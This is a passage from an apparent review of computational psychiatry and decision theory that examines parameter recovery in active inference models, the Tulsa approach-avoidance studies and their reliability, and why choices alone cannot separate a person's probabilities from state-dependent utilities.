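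Poschl compared three models. The first has a fixed precision. In the second, precision falls when the agent is unsure which arm is better. The third has two "value profiles", each of which sets a precision and how readily the agent asks for hints, and blends them according to how likely the agent thinks a volatile period is. Each model generated five records of 400 trials, and Poschl fitted all three models to every record. The score combines the fit to held-out trials with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better.

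| Model that generated the choices | Score of fixed precision | Score of uncertainty-dependent precision | Score of value profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed precision | **9.1** | 17.4 | 57.4 |
| Uncertainty-dependent precision | **12.1** | 18.4 | 56.8 |
| Value profiles | 189.6 | 173.0 | **74.1** |

The comparison correctly identified the value-profile agents but selected the fixed-precision model for the uncertainty-dependent agents. The penalty accounts for only 2 of the 6.3 points between those two models, and the wrong model predicted the held-out choices better even without it. Poschl's explanation is that changes in precision have little effect on behavior in this task. The search settings may also have contributed. The choices were nearly deterministic, which favors high precisions, and the initial search allowed values up to 16 for the fixed-precision model but only up to 8 for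 the other.

The estimates for the value profiles were also mixed. The simulated agents had a precision of 2 in volatile periods and 4 in stable ones. In the run that Poschl reports in detail, all five rounds of cross-validation returned 5 for both, the highest value the search allowed. The fit correctly found a stronger habit of asking for hints in volatile periods. Poschl treats this as successful recovery of the model's structure and concludes that the agents adapted mainly through their habits and not through precision, although their precision was in fact twice as high in stable periods. If a fit to human choices gave the same result, it would not show that people's precision stayed constant. The agreement between the five rounds is little reassurance, since any two of them share three quarters of the data used for fitting.

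### Why recovery tests miss false assumptions about beliefs

Poschl used the same A, B and D in every model, both to simulate the agents and to fit them. This is normal in a recovery test. A researcher who fixes the believed payout of the better arm at 90% in both steps can therefore recover every simulated preference correctly, but the test does not cover a real participant who believes the payout is 75%.

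The researcher's assumption needs to match the subject's belief, even if that belief is false. Poschl's agents believed that the arms swap with a probability of 5% per trial, although in volatile periods they swapped every ten trials. This did not affect the test, because the fitting program also used 5%. A human participant might notice the faster swaps and expect one on 10% of trials. Starting from even odds, and allowing for one possible swap after a hint, this participant would be 78% sure which arm is better. The program, still using 5%, would calculate 81.5%. Because it holds the outcome preferences fixed, it would compensate by setting precision about 11% too low.

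Researchers who work with diffusion models treat false assumptions as a separate problem. *Lévy Versus Wiener* first tests recovery with models that "make no false assumptions", and uses the results as a baseline for measuring how much recovery worsens when the model is wrong. *Problems when fixing the response bias parameter z in drift diffusion analysis* simulates subjects who begin each decision either midway between the two responses or closer to one of them. One of the fitting methods assumed the midpoint, and its estimates of the other parameters were unbiased only when that assumption was true.

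Estimating a parameter can be worthwhile even if the data determine it poorly. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* simulated subjects whose starting point varied from trial to trial. A fit that included this variability recovered its size only moderately well, with correlations below 0.57, but the biases in the other parameters were moderate. A fit that omitted it markedly underestimated three of the other parameters and overestimated two. By the same reasoning, a vague estimate of a person's beliefs can distort the estimated preferences less than a precise but false assumption.

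A researcher can extend the recovery test by simulating agents with one set of beliefs and fitting a model that assumes another. If the true belief were 75% and the model assumed 90%, the fit would understate the preference by more than a third. The test measures how much a false assumption would affect the estimate, but the researcher needs other evidence, such as asking the participant, to find out what the participant actually believes.

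## What fitted models have shown about people, and how reliable they are

Ryan Smith, Martin Paulus and their colleagues at the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Tulsa, Oklahoma, have fitted the same active inference model to the choices of nearly a thousand people, most of them with depression, an anxiety disorder or a substance use disorder. They study approach–avoidance conflict, in which one option brings both something a person wants and something they would rather avoid, as when someone with social anxiety is deciding whether to go to a party.

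### Points and unpleasant pictures

In the Tulsa task, the participant moves an avatar to one of nine positions on a runway. On a conflict trial, one end stands for a pleasant picture and sound with no points, and the other for an unpleasant picture and sound, such as a scene of violence or a scream, with 2, 4 or 6 points. Each outcome has a 90% chance of occurring if the avatar is at its end of the runway, and the chance falls by 10 percentage points with each step away. The remaining trials offer a choice between pleasant and unpleasant pictures without points, or between 2 points and none with pleasant pictures at both ends. The instructions explain the probabilities. The points earn no money.

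*Greater decision uncertainty characterizes a transdiagnostic patient sample during approach-avoidance conflict* (Smith, Kirlic and Stewart, 2020) estimated two parameters for each person from 60 trials. Emotion conflict is a preference that measures, in points, how strongly the person dislikes the unpleasant outcome. Someone with an emotion conflict of 4 prefers the unpleasant outcome to the pleasant one if it comes with 6 points, but not if it comes with 2. Decision uncertainty is β, so a higher value means lower policy precision, which makes choices less consistent and closer to the middle of the runway. The researchers fixed the rest of the model, setting A to the probabilities in the instructions, the value of the pleasant outcome to 0 and the value of each point to 1.

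They also tried to estimate how much each person values a point, but could not recover this from simulated choices, because stronger preferences and lower precision again offset each other. Participants always know the type of trial and where the avatar is, so they have no information to gain, and the log odds of choosing one position over another are

γ Δp (nv − d)

Here Δp is the difference in the chance of the unpleasant outcome between the positions, n is the number of points that come with that outcome, v is how much the person values a point, and d is how much they dislike the picture. Setting v to 1 for everyone removes the ambiguity but turns emotion conflict into the ratio d/v. A low estimate can therefore mean that a person minds the pictures less or wants the points more.

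In the first sample of 478 people, both clinical groups had higher decision uncertainty than healthy participants, and emotion conflict was lowest in people with substance use disorders. *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (Mehta, Hakimi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with 480 new people, 287 of whom returned a year later. The table shows the averages for this second sample.

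| Group | People at first visit | Emotion conflict, first visit | Decision uncertainty, first visit | Decision uncertainty, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 97 | 3.53 | 3.96 | 3.22 |
| Depression or anxiety | 208 | 2.97 | 4.14 | 3.51 |
| Substance use disorder | 175 | 1.69 | 5.26 | 3.63 |

The difference in emotion conflict replicated, mainly because of the women in the sample. The difference in decision uncertainty between patients and healthy people did not replicate, although people with substance use disorders still had higher decision uncertainty than those with depression or anxiety. At follow-up, the model's most probable position matched the participant's choice on about 81% of trials, compared with 11% for random guessing.

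The emotion conflict result surprised the researchers because clinicians associate anxiety and depression with too much avoidance, and these patients avoided less. Mehta and colleagues list several possible reasons. Healthy people may put their feelings ahead of small rewards. Patients may hate to miss out on a reward, trust their bodily signals less, respond weakly to unpleasant things, or already feel so bad that a picture makes little difference. They may also collect points because they think the experimenters expect it. This last explanation concerns a belief, and is plausible because the points buy nothing.

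Beliefs about the pictures can also affect the estimate, because the model treats all unpleasant outcomes as a single outcome. Suppose a participant would give up 6 points to avoid a violent picture, doesn't mind milder ones, and expects half of the unpleasant pictures to be mild. This person has an emotion conflict of 3, the same as someone who would give up 3 points to avoid any unpleasant picture.

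Estimates of decision uncertainty (β) can also be too high if people believe the odds are less extreme than stated. If people with substance use disorders believed the ends of the runway gave odds of 80 to 20 instead of 90 to 10, with equal steps in between, every Δp would shrink by a quarter, and a fit that assumed the stated odds would overestimate β by a third. In the second sample, this group's average β at the first visit was a third higher than the healthy group's. The gap in the first sample was larger (5.01 against 2.80 among those who returned a year later), and explaining it this way would require a belief in odds of about 72 to 28.

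The design offers some protection against this problem, since participants do not have to learn the odds by trial and error. After the task, they rated eight statements about it. People with higher decision uncertainty more often said they found it hard to decide which outcome they wanted (a correlation of 0.42 at follow-up in the second sample), which suggests unclear preferences more than a misjudgment of the odds. But none of the eight statements concerned the odds themselves. The ratings also provide less support for emotion conflict than the size of the correlations suggests. The strongest correlation, −0.77, is with the statement about always trying to move all the way towards the most points, which describes the choices that the researchers had fitted. The correlation with feeling anxious about the pictures, a more independent check, is 0.34.

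The groups may also have differed in how well they understood the instructions. In both samples, people with substance use disorders scored lower on a reading test, and in the first sample lower scores went with higher decision uncertainty. Smith, Kirlic and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict*, therefore compared groups matched for age and reading score. People with substance use disorders still had higher decision uncertainty and lower emotion conflict than healthy people, so reading ability alone does not explain the results.

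### Action biases as beliefs

A 2023 study of early psychosis used a model whose free parameters included some beliefs. The researchers tested 31 healthy people, 23 people at risk of psychosis and 26 patients in a first episode. On each trial, the participant saw one of four images and either pressed a button ("go") or held back ("no-go"). Two images offered a chance to win 50 pence, and the other two carried a risk of losing 50 pence. In each pair, "go" was the better response to one image and "no-go" was the better response to the other. Participants had to learn which response was better from outcomes that favored it only 80% of the time.

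People generally find it easier to act to win and to hold back to avoid a loss. Participants in all three groups showed this Pavlovian bias. They were about 15 percentage points more accurate when they had to act to win than when they had to act to avoid losing. Reinforcement learning models usually represent the bias as a fixed push towards one response. The active inference model represents it as a prior belief that acting is probably right when there is something to win, which experience can correct. The researchers estimated this belief, its counterpart for losses, and a belief about how common winning situations are. They also estimated how strongly participants preferred wins to losses, the prior on policy precision, and a rate of forgetting. The model assumes that people draw correct conclusions from whatever they remember.

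Patients in a first episode were about 14 points less accurate than the other two groups. Of the six parameters, only forgetting differed significantly in the main comparison. The researchers also concluded that these patients had reduced policy precision, but the evidence is weak. The three-group test showed only a trend, and the significant follow-up comparison was between healthy people and those at risk.

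The same researchers had already fitted a reinforcement learning model to these choices and concluded that both clinical groups were less sensitive to reward and punishment, whereas the active inference model suggests that they forget more. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the earlier analysis fitted each group separately, which can exaggerate differences between groups. The researchers also explain that the reinforcement learning model accounts for the contrast between winning and losing through sensitivity to outcomes, while the active inference model accounts for it through beliefs about the world.

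What looks like forgetting may also reflect a participant's beliefs. Participants who think the right response to an image may change have good reason to give outcomes less weight the longer ago they occurred, and their choices would then look like those of someone with a poor memory. The researchers mention such beliefs as a possible factor, but the task cannot separate them from forgetting. The model also fitted the patients' choices less well than those of healthy people, so the patients may have approached the task in a way that none of the six parameters describes.

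### How repeatable the estimates are

If a parameter describes a lasting trait, a second session should give a similar value. Researchers often measure this repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in an estimate that reflects stable differences between people. An ICC of 1 is perfect. The version used in the Tulsa studies is not affected by changes that are equal for everyone, such as the general fall in decision uncertainty after a year.

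| Interval and sample | ICC of emotion conflict | ICC of decision uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 weeks, 30 healthy people | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| One year, first sample | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| One year, second sample | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Smith and colleagues recovered both parameters well from simulated choices, with correlations of 0.90 or more. They suggest that the lower one-year figure for emotion conflict in the first sample may reflect real changes in how people decide, whereas decision uncertainty is hard to measure even over a few weeks. An ICC of 0.57 limits what a clinician could do with one person's score, because even if the person had not changed, the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation about 0.93 times that of scores across the whole sample.

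Two studies from 2026 examined the same questions for other kinds of model. Jaffré and colleagues tested 72 healthy volunteers twice, four weeks apart, using the rating and choice tasks from the previous section and a task in which volunteers squeezed a hand grip for sums between 1 cent and 20 euros. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, tested 163 healthy volunteers twice, two weeks apart. They asked for a mood rating after every trial of a lottery, a quiz or a set of puzzles, and modeled mood as a baseline plus the fading effect of recent successes and failures.

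| Task | Parameter | Recovery from simulated data | Agreement between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | Value of rewards | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Ratings and choices | Value of punishments | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Ratings and choices | Value of efforts | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Hand grip | Weight of money | about 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Hand grip | Cost of effort | about 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Hand grip | Fatigue | 0.4–0.5 | 0.28 |
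| Quiz | Baseline mood | above 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Quiz | Effect of feedback on mood | above 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Quiz | Persistence of past feedback | 0.51–0.94, depending on the model | 0.22 |
| Quiz | Effect of mood on how feedback feels | below 0.40 | not significant |

(The last column gives ICCs for the first two tasks and ordinary correlations for the quiz.)

Good recovery did not guarantee stability. The fit recovered effort cost almost as well as reward value, but effort cost had a much lower ICC. Parameters that the fit recovered poorly were consistently unstable as well. Fatigue was hard to recover because a steeper rise in effort cost over the session looks much like a higher cost throughout.

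The mood study also shows that the evidence for a model can be strong even when its parameters are poorly measured. The model comparison favored a version in which mood affects how good or bad feedback feels, with a probability above 99%. Yet the size of this effect was hard to recover, did not correlate significantly between sessions in any of the three tasks, and averaged close to zero. Carrillo and colleagues explain that a longer memory for feedback can partly mimic the effect. In their simulations, the comparison also chose the simpler model even when good and bad outcomes had different weights.

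The estimates might have depended on the sequence of feedback a participant received. The puzzles had no single correct answer, so the researchers could decide the feedback in advance. The effect of feedback on mood correlated at 0.77 between sessions with the same sequence and at 0.59 between sessions with different sequences, but this difference was not significant.

Simple measures were often at least as stable as the parameters. In the quiz, people's average mood ratings correlated at 0.74 between sessions, compared with 0.59 for the model's baseline. *Reward-specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* tested young people about every nine months. Over the early sessions, the correlations were 0.11 to 0.48 for the parameters and 0.36 to 0.54 for conventional scores. A researcher who only wants a repeatable number may not need a model. The main reason to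 fit one is to learn why people behave as they do, which requires the parameters to measure what their names suggest.

### Why a stable parameter can have the wrong name

A test–retest correlation compares two estimates from the same model. If a participant believes that the ends of the runway give odds of 80 to 20, and still believes it a year later, the fit will overestimate decision uncertainty by about the same amount both times. This error increases the measured reliability because it consistently sets the participant apart from others.

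A better test of a parameter's name is whether the parameter correlates with others that are supposed to measure the same thing. Jaffré and colleagues measured sensitivity to reward in two ways, from ratings and choices (ICC 0.69) and from hand grip (ICC 0.55). If both measured a single trait, with independent errors, they should correlate at about 0.6. The actual correlation was −0.11, not significantly different from zero. The two measures of sensitivity to effort did not correlate significantly either. Each task seems to measure something fairly stable, but "sensitivity to reward" cannot be an accurate name for both measures. Most of the rewards in the rating task were imaginary, such as a cookie or a pack of cards, while the grip task paid money for physical force.

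In an experiment from *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, people's estimated sensitivity to reward and punishment nearly tripled between the first session and a second one three days later, then leveled off. The participants probably understood the task better and chose more consistently, which the model could only represent as greater sensitivity. They are unlikely to have come to care three times as much about the outcomes. Many clinical studies use only a first session, when such differences in understanding are likely to be largest.

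*Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* had the same people perform the Stroop task in some blocks with instructions to try hard and in others with instructions to relax, then rate how demanding each had been. This is more informative than a second identical session because a parameter that represents motivation should change between the two kinds of block. But an instruction to try hard could also change what people believe about the value of trying.

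Even a clear effect on an important outcome may not identify its cause. In the simulations in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, more precise bodily sensations and stronger preferences both improved the agent's average survival across 72 environments, so survival alone did not show which had changed.

### Prediction without interpretation

A defender of these models can reply that a parameter can be useful even if it is misnamed. Doctors use many markers whose causes they only partly understand. When their parameters failed to predict most changes in symptoms, Smith and colleagues similarly suggested that the task may serve best as a stable marker of diagnosis.

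The best evidence for this reply comes from Mehta and colleagues, who combined both Tulsa samples and trained classifiers to tell 320 patients with only depression or anxiety from 51 with only substance use disorders. On people left out of the training, the best classifier achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates in the two groups) of 71%. Age and sex alone gave 47%, no better than guessing. Removing decision uncertainty from the inputs reduced accuracy to 59%, and removing emotion conflict reduced it to 51%. Both parameters therefore help predict diagnosis, whatever they represent.

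These results do not yet make a useful clinical test. The classifier left out healthy people, so its performance does not show whether the estimates can detect illness. It also used estimates from both visits to identify diagnoses that interviewers had made at the first. A ten-item drug questionnaire separates the groups much more clearly, with average scores in the second sample of 7.5 for people with substance use disorders and 0.4 for those with depression or anxiety. Mehta and colleagues compared the parameters only with age and sex, and did not test whether a person's average position on the runway and the variability of their choices would have done as well without a model.

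The go/no-go study compared how well the model's output and accuracy scores distinguished first-episode patients from healthy people. The area under the curve was 0.79 with the model's output and 0.81 with accuracy scores alone. This measure is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 means guessing. Combining the two gave 0.88, which suggests that the model adds information. But the researchers did not check these figures on new participants, and eleven predictors can easily overfit data from 57 people. One of the predictors was how well the model fit the data, which does not represent a belief or preference.

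The evidence that fitted parameters predict later outcomes is weaker. In the first Tulsa sample, higher emotion conflict predicted a larger rise in a questionnaire score for behavioral inhibition over the following year (p = 0.04). Testing two parameters against about ten scores would often produce one result this strong by chance, and this one did not replicate. The only such prediction found in both samples used the average runway position on trials with 2 points, which is a raw measure of behavior.

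Jaffré and colleagues add that a parameter that differs between groups may still not classify individuals accurately. In this field, patients and healthy people typically differ by 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations. With differences of that size, a single normally distributed parameter would classify only 60% to 67% of people correctly, even with the best possible cutoff. Jaffré and colleagues expect a combination of several parameters to classify people more accurately.

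A parameter's name matters most when a clinician wants to change the behavior. Pedersen, Ironside and colleagues (2021), in *Computational phenotyping of brain-behavior dynamics underlying approach-avoidance conflict in major depressive disorder*, used a different model and task, and also found that their parameters helped to classify patients. They attributed the patients' choices to reduced sensitivity to reward. In the Tulsa model, valuing points less would raise emotion conflict, but people with depression had lower emotion conflict than healthy people. The tasks differ enough that both results may be correct. Still, a therapist who relied on Pedersen and colleagues would try to make rewards matter more to the patient, while one who relied on the Tulsa estimates might conclude that rewards, or the wish to please the experimenter, already mattered too much.

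## Why one-off choices cannot separate probability from utility

In the earlier two-arm example, a person with c = 4 who believed that the better arm pays out 75% of the time made the same choices as a person with c = 2.5 who believed 90%. A wider range of offers would seem to separate them. Suppose a researcher lets each person choose between the better arm and a lottery with a known 80% chance of the same reward. The person who believes 75% prefers the lottery, and the person who believes 90% prefers the arm. The researcher could vary the lottery's odds until each person is indifferent, and so infer each person's belief without knowing how much they want the reward.

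This method assumes that the reward is worth the same to the person whether or not the arm is going to pay out. Someone who is indifferent at 90% may believe that the arm pays out 90% of the time. But they would also be indifferent at 90% if they believed 75% and valued the reward three times as much when the arm is going to pay out as when it isn't. If the value of a reward can vary like this, no set of one-off choices, however large, is enough to tell us what a person believes.

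### The substitution

In decision theory, a state is a full description of whatever the person is unsure about, such as whether it will rain. An act yields a prize in each state. The person chooses an act, finds out the state and collects the prize. There is no chance to learn anything first, so the information term of active inference plays no part. The expected utility of an act f is

V(f) = Σ_s p(s) U(s, f(s))

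Here p(s) is the probability the person gives to state s, and U(s, x) is the value of prize x in that state. If U changes with s, the person has state-dependent utility, which is common. Baccelli (2015) notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that researchers in insurance economics routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health.

Now take any other probabilities q that are zero in the same states as p. Wherever they are above zero, define a new utility

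W(s, x) = [p(s) / q(s)] × U(s, x)

Multiplying both sides by q(s) gives q(s)W(s, x) = p(s)U(s, x) for every state and prize. In states with zero probability, both products are zero. The two sums therefore agree term by term, and

Σ_s q(s) W(s, f(s)) = Σ_s p(s) U(s, f(s))

Every act keeps its score, so every ranking of acts stays the same. If a person chooses noisily with a fixed precision γ, their choice probabilities also stay the same, because these depend only on the scores.

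*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) illustrates the result with a person who is indifferent between betting on an event and betting against it, whatever the stakes. The person could give the event a probability of 1/2 and value prizes the same either way. But the person could also give it a probability of 1/3, and value every prize 1.5 times as much if the event happens and 0.75 times as much if it doesn't, because 1/3 × 1.5 and 2/3 × 0.75 both equal 1/2. Such alternative explanations can reverse which states the person considers more likely, and there is always one in which the person considers all the possible states equally likely.

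Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, conclude that only the products p(s)U(s, x) have empirical meaning. Under mild technical conditions, choices determine these products up to a common scale and a separate constant for each state. The constants remain unknown because how pleasant or unpleasant a state is in itself does not affect choice. Someone's dread of rain, for example, changes the expected utility of every act by the same amount. We also cannot tell from choices whether a state has a large influence because it is probable or because the prizes make a large difference in it.

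### How Savage obtained a unique probability

The substitution seems to contradict a theorem that many economists and statisticians treat as proof that choices reveal beliefs. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain postulates acts as if maximizing expected utility, with a unique probability for every event.

Two of the postulates, P3 and P4, restrict how preferences can vary between states. P3 requires roughly that if one prize is better than another, it is also better in every state that affects the person's choices. P4 requires that changing the stakes does not change which event a person would rather bet on. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if a particular horse wins must also prefer the bet on rain when the prize is $10.

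Baccelli's 2015 paper examines how much these postulates achieve using the case of Mr. Smith, from Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Mrs. Smith is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr. Smith is himself a surgeon. His wife wants to know what he thinks her chances are, and a decision theorist tries to infer this from his bets. If she lives, x dollars are worth x to him, but if she dies, their value depends on how he reacts.

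| Mr. Smith's reaction to her death | Value of x dollars if she dies | His belief that she will die | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent belief, because P4 fails |
| He rejects worldly goods | −x | 1/3 | No possible belief, because P3 fails |
| Nothing matters to him any more | The same for every x | 1/2 | A probability of 0 |
| He enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | A probability of 1/3 |

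A researcher can detect the first two reactions because they lead to choices that violate the postulates. For example, suppose one bet pays out if Mr. Smith's wife dies, and another pays out on a more specific event in which she survives, to which he gives a probability of 10%. With a prize of $100, the cautious Mr. Smith prefers the bet on the specific event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of $9, he prefers the bet on her death, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The postulates don't allow the size of the prize to change which bet he prefers, so a researcher who tried both prizes would notice the violation.

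The other two reactions satisfy every postulate. If Mr. Smith enjoys money half as much after her death, a dollar won if she lives has an expected value of 1/2, and a dollar won if she dies has an expected value of 1/4. Savage's method turns this two-to-one ratio into probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. His wife would conclude that her chances are better than he thinks. If nothing matters to him after her death, the method assigns her survival a probability of 1.

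Savage's probability is unique only among descriptions in which each prize has the same utility in every state. Karni explains in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that the theorem implicitly assumes utility is constant across states in this way. The postulates guarantee that a description of this kind fits the person's choices, but not that it is true of the person.

In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler derivation that uses lotteries with known odds, much as the researcher did with the two arms. Suppose a person is indifferent between winning a prize if event E happens and winning it with a known chance r. If winning nothing has a utility of zero in both cases, then

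r = p(E) U_E / [p(E) U_E + (1 − p(E)) U_N]

where U_E is the value of the prize if E happens and U_N is its value if E doesn't happen. The chance r equals the person's probability of E only if U_E = U_N. With a probability of 0.75 and a prize worth three times as much if E happens, r is 2.25/2.5 = 0.9, as in the example of the arm. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, show that a rival set of axioms, which allows state-dependent preferences, can yield different probabilities from those of Anscombe and Aumann even when a person's preferences appear not to depend on the state.

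The philosopher Frank Ramsey had earlier proposed to start from an "ethically neutral" event, one that the person does not care about either way, and use it as a standard for a probability of one half. Baccelli replies that this proposal needs the same assumption. Some later writers call an event neutral if the person is indifferent to swapping the two prizes in a bet on it. The person in Baccelli's example is indifferent to the swap but may still give the event a probability of 1/3. Ramsey himself required that the person not mind whether the event happens, but such a person can still get more out of a prize in one case than in the other.

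### Dollars and yen

The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example in 1990 where the assumption of constant value leads to two different answers about a person's probabilities. In the three possible states, a dollar is worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. The person values money in proportion to what it is worth in either currency, and is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays one dollar in one of the states.

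A researcher who assumes that a dollar has the same value in every state concludes that the person gives each state a probability of 1/3. A second researcher pays in yen. The person most wants to win 100 yen in the first state, where it buys a dollar, and least wants to win it in the third, where it buys only 67 cents. If a yen has the same value in every state, these preferences mean that the person considers the first state most likely. The probabilities must then be in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.667, and dividing each number by their sum, 2.467, gives the last column.

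| Yen per dollar | What 100 yen are worth | Probability if dollars are constant in value | Probability if yen are constant in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.00 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | $0.80 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | $0.67 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

Both researchers describe the same preferences, and each finds that they satisfy the axioms for bets in the currency used. Offering the person choices between the currencies does not settle which researcher is right. The person prefers 110 yen to a dollar in the first state, and a dollar to 110 yen in the other two. These choices reveal that the value of a yen relative to a dollar varies between the states, but not whether the dollar's value is constant, the yen's is, or neither is.

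The two sets of probabilities would lead the researchers to judge the person differently. If the three exchange rates in fact occur equally often, the researcher who works in dollars would conclude that the person's beliefs are accurate, while the one who works in yen would conclude that the person overestimates the chance of a weak dollar.

### The umbrella

Evidence might seem to offer a way out, because it changes beliefs and leaves preferences alone. A person carries an umbrella when

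(chance of rain) × (loss from getting wet) > cost of carrying it

Ann thinks the chance of rain is 0.2 and would lose 10 units of utility by getting wet. Bob thinks the chance is 0.5 and would lose 4. Without an umbrella, each has an expected loss of 2, so both carry one if doing so loses them less than 2 and leave it at home if it loses them more.

Both then see a forecast that is four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies the odds of rain by four. Ann's odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5, and her expected loss rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. Bob's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8, and his expected loss rises to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If the loss from carrying an umbrella is 4, or any other amount between 3.2 and 5, Ann now takes one and Bob doesn't.

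The forecast separates them only because the calculation assumes that carrying an umbrella lowers utility by the same amount in rain and in sun. Carl, like Bob, starts with a 0.5 probability of rain and would lose 4 by getting wet, but he minds carrying an umbrella much less in rain than in sun. His utilities are Ann's multiplied by p/q, which is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in rain and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in sun. Ann loses 4 by carrying an umbrella in any weather, so Carl loses 1.6 in rain and 6.4 in sun. Before the forecast, his expected loss from carrying it is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 4, the same as hers. After the forecast, it is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 2.56.

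| | Chance of rain before the forecast | Chance of rain after it | Expected loss without an umbrella | Expected cost of carrying one | Takes the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 | No |
| Carl | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.56 | Yes |

Carl and Ann make the same choice at every cost, not just at 4. His expected cost after the forecast is always 0.64 times hers, so he takes the umbrella whenever it costs Ann less than 3.2/0.64 = 5, which is also her limit.

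The same holds for any evidence, provided both people agree on how probable it is in each state. Let λ(s) be that probability. Bayes' rule changes p(s) to λ(s)p(s)/Z_p, where Z_p is the sum of λ(s)p(s) over all states, and it changes q(s) to λ(s)q(s)/Z_q in the same way. The new score of an act for the person with beliefs q and utilities W is

(1/Z_q) Σ_s λ(s) q(s) W(s, f(s)) = (1/Z_q) Σ_s λ(s) p(s) U(s, f(s)) = (Z_p/Z_q) × (the new score for the person with p and U)

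The factor Z_p/Z_q is positive and the same for every act, so the two people still rank all acts alike. For Ann and Carl, it is 1.6/2.5 = 0.64. Further evidence may change what they choose, but their rankings will still agree for the same reason. Wakker and Zank prove this in general, building on earlier work by Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind. They also show that a researcher can update the products directly, multiplying each by the probability of the evidence given that state, without splitting them into probabilities and utilities.

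A model of noisy choice complicates this slightly. Ann's advantage from taking the umbrella at a cost of 4 is 5 − 4 = 1, and Carl's is 3.2 − 2.56 = 0.64. With precision γ = 1, Ann takes it 73% of the time and Carl 65%, although their choice probabilities were identical before the forecast. A researcher who knew that the forecast leaves precision unchanged could use this difference to tell them apart. But if Carl's precision rises to 1/0.64 (about 1.56), the difference disappears. Separating their beliefs this way therefore replaces an assumption about the value of umbrellas with the assumption that γ stays constant.

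### Is there a true probability to find?

Some theorists conclude that the probability in such a model is a convention, a view Elliott calls constructivism in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. On this view, preferences are fundamental, and probabilities and utilities are only a way to describe patterns in them. Elliott quotes the philosopher Patrick Maher, who called attributions of probability and utility "a device for interpreting a person's preferences". If so, there is no fact about whether the person in the currency example really gives the first state a probability of 0.33 or 0.41, just as there is no fact about whether a distance is really in miles or kilometers.

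The convention works well for many practical purposes. In *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, Nau (1995) found that some small gambles for money reveal a person's probabilities distorted by how much an extra dollar is worth to them in each state, while others reveal their utilities with the opposite distortion. The distortions cancel, so the gambles still determine which decision is best for the person. In later work, Nau showed that a person's betting rates for money follow Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, so an analyst can update them without finding the "true" prior. This holds if, given whether the hypothesis is true, the person has no stake in the experiment and no influence over its result.

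But the convention does not help someone who wants to know what another person believes. Suppose Mrs. Smith wants a surgeon's opinion of her chances, and he thinks the probability is 1/2. A probability of 2/3 is no use to her, even if it predicts his bets perfectly. Baccelli makes this objection and adds that even prediction can fail in some settings where people interact strategically over time.

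Psychiatry has the same need. Suppose that a patient with depression and a healthy volunteer both think that next month is as likely to be bad as good, but the patient gets only half as much out of money in a bad month as in a good one. A researcher who assumes that money has a constant value would infer from their bets that the patient sees a 1/3 chance of a bad month and the volunteer a 1/2 chance, which makes the patient look more optimistic. The researcher could not defend that assumption as a convention if the purpose of the study is to learn whether patients are pessimistic.

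Elliott defends the opposite view, realism, which holds that degrees of belief are real psychological states that help cause preferences. A realist has to explain which differences between two descriptions of a person matter. Some clearly don't. For example, we could replace every probability p with 10^p, so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain event gets 10, and rewrite the expected utility formula with multiplication in place of addition. The choices stay the same, and Elliott regards the result as the same psychology in a different notation.

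Elliott argues that the p, q substitution, by contrast, cannot be a change of notation. A change of notation gives each old value exactly one new value, but in Baccelli's example, a prize with a utility of 4 has a utility after the substitution of 6 if the event happens and 3 if it doesn't. Expected utility theory also allows any set of beliefs to go with any set of utilities, and a change of notation has to preserve this independence. Elliott concludes that the two descriptions attribute different mental states to the person, even though they predict identical choices.

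This is a good reason to treat the two descriptions as rival hypotheses, but it does not show which is correct. It also assumes that beliefs exist independently of preferences, which constructivists deny. Mr. Smith's case supports this assumption, because even if he never made a bet, his opinion as a surgeon would affect what he tells a colleague or how surprised he is by the outcome.

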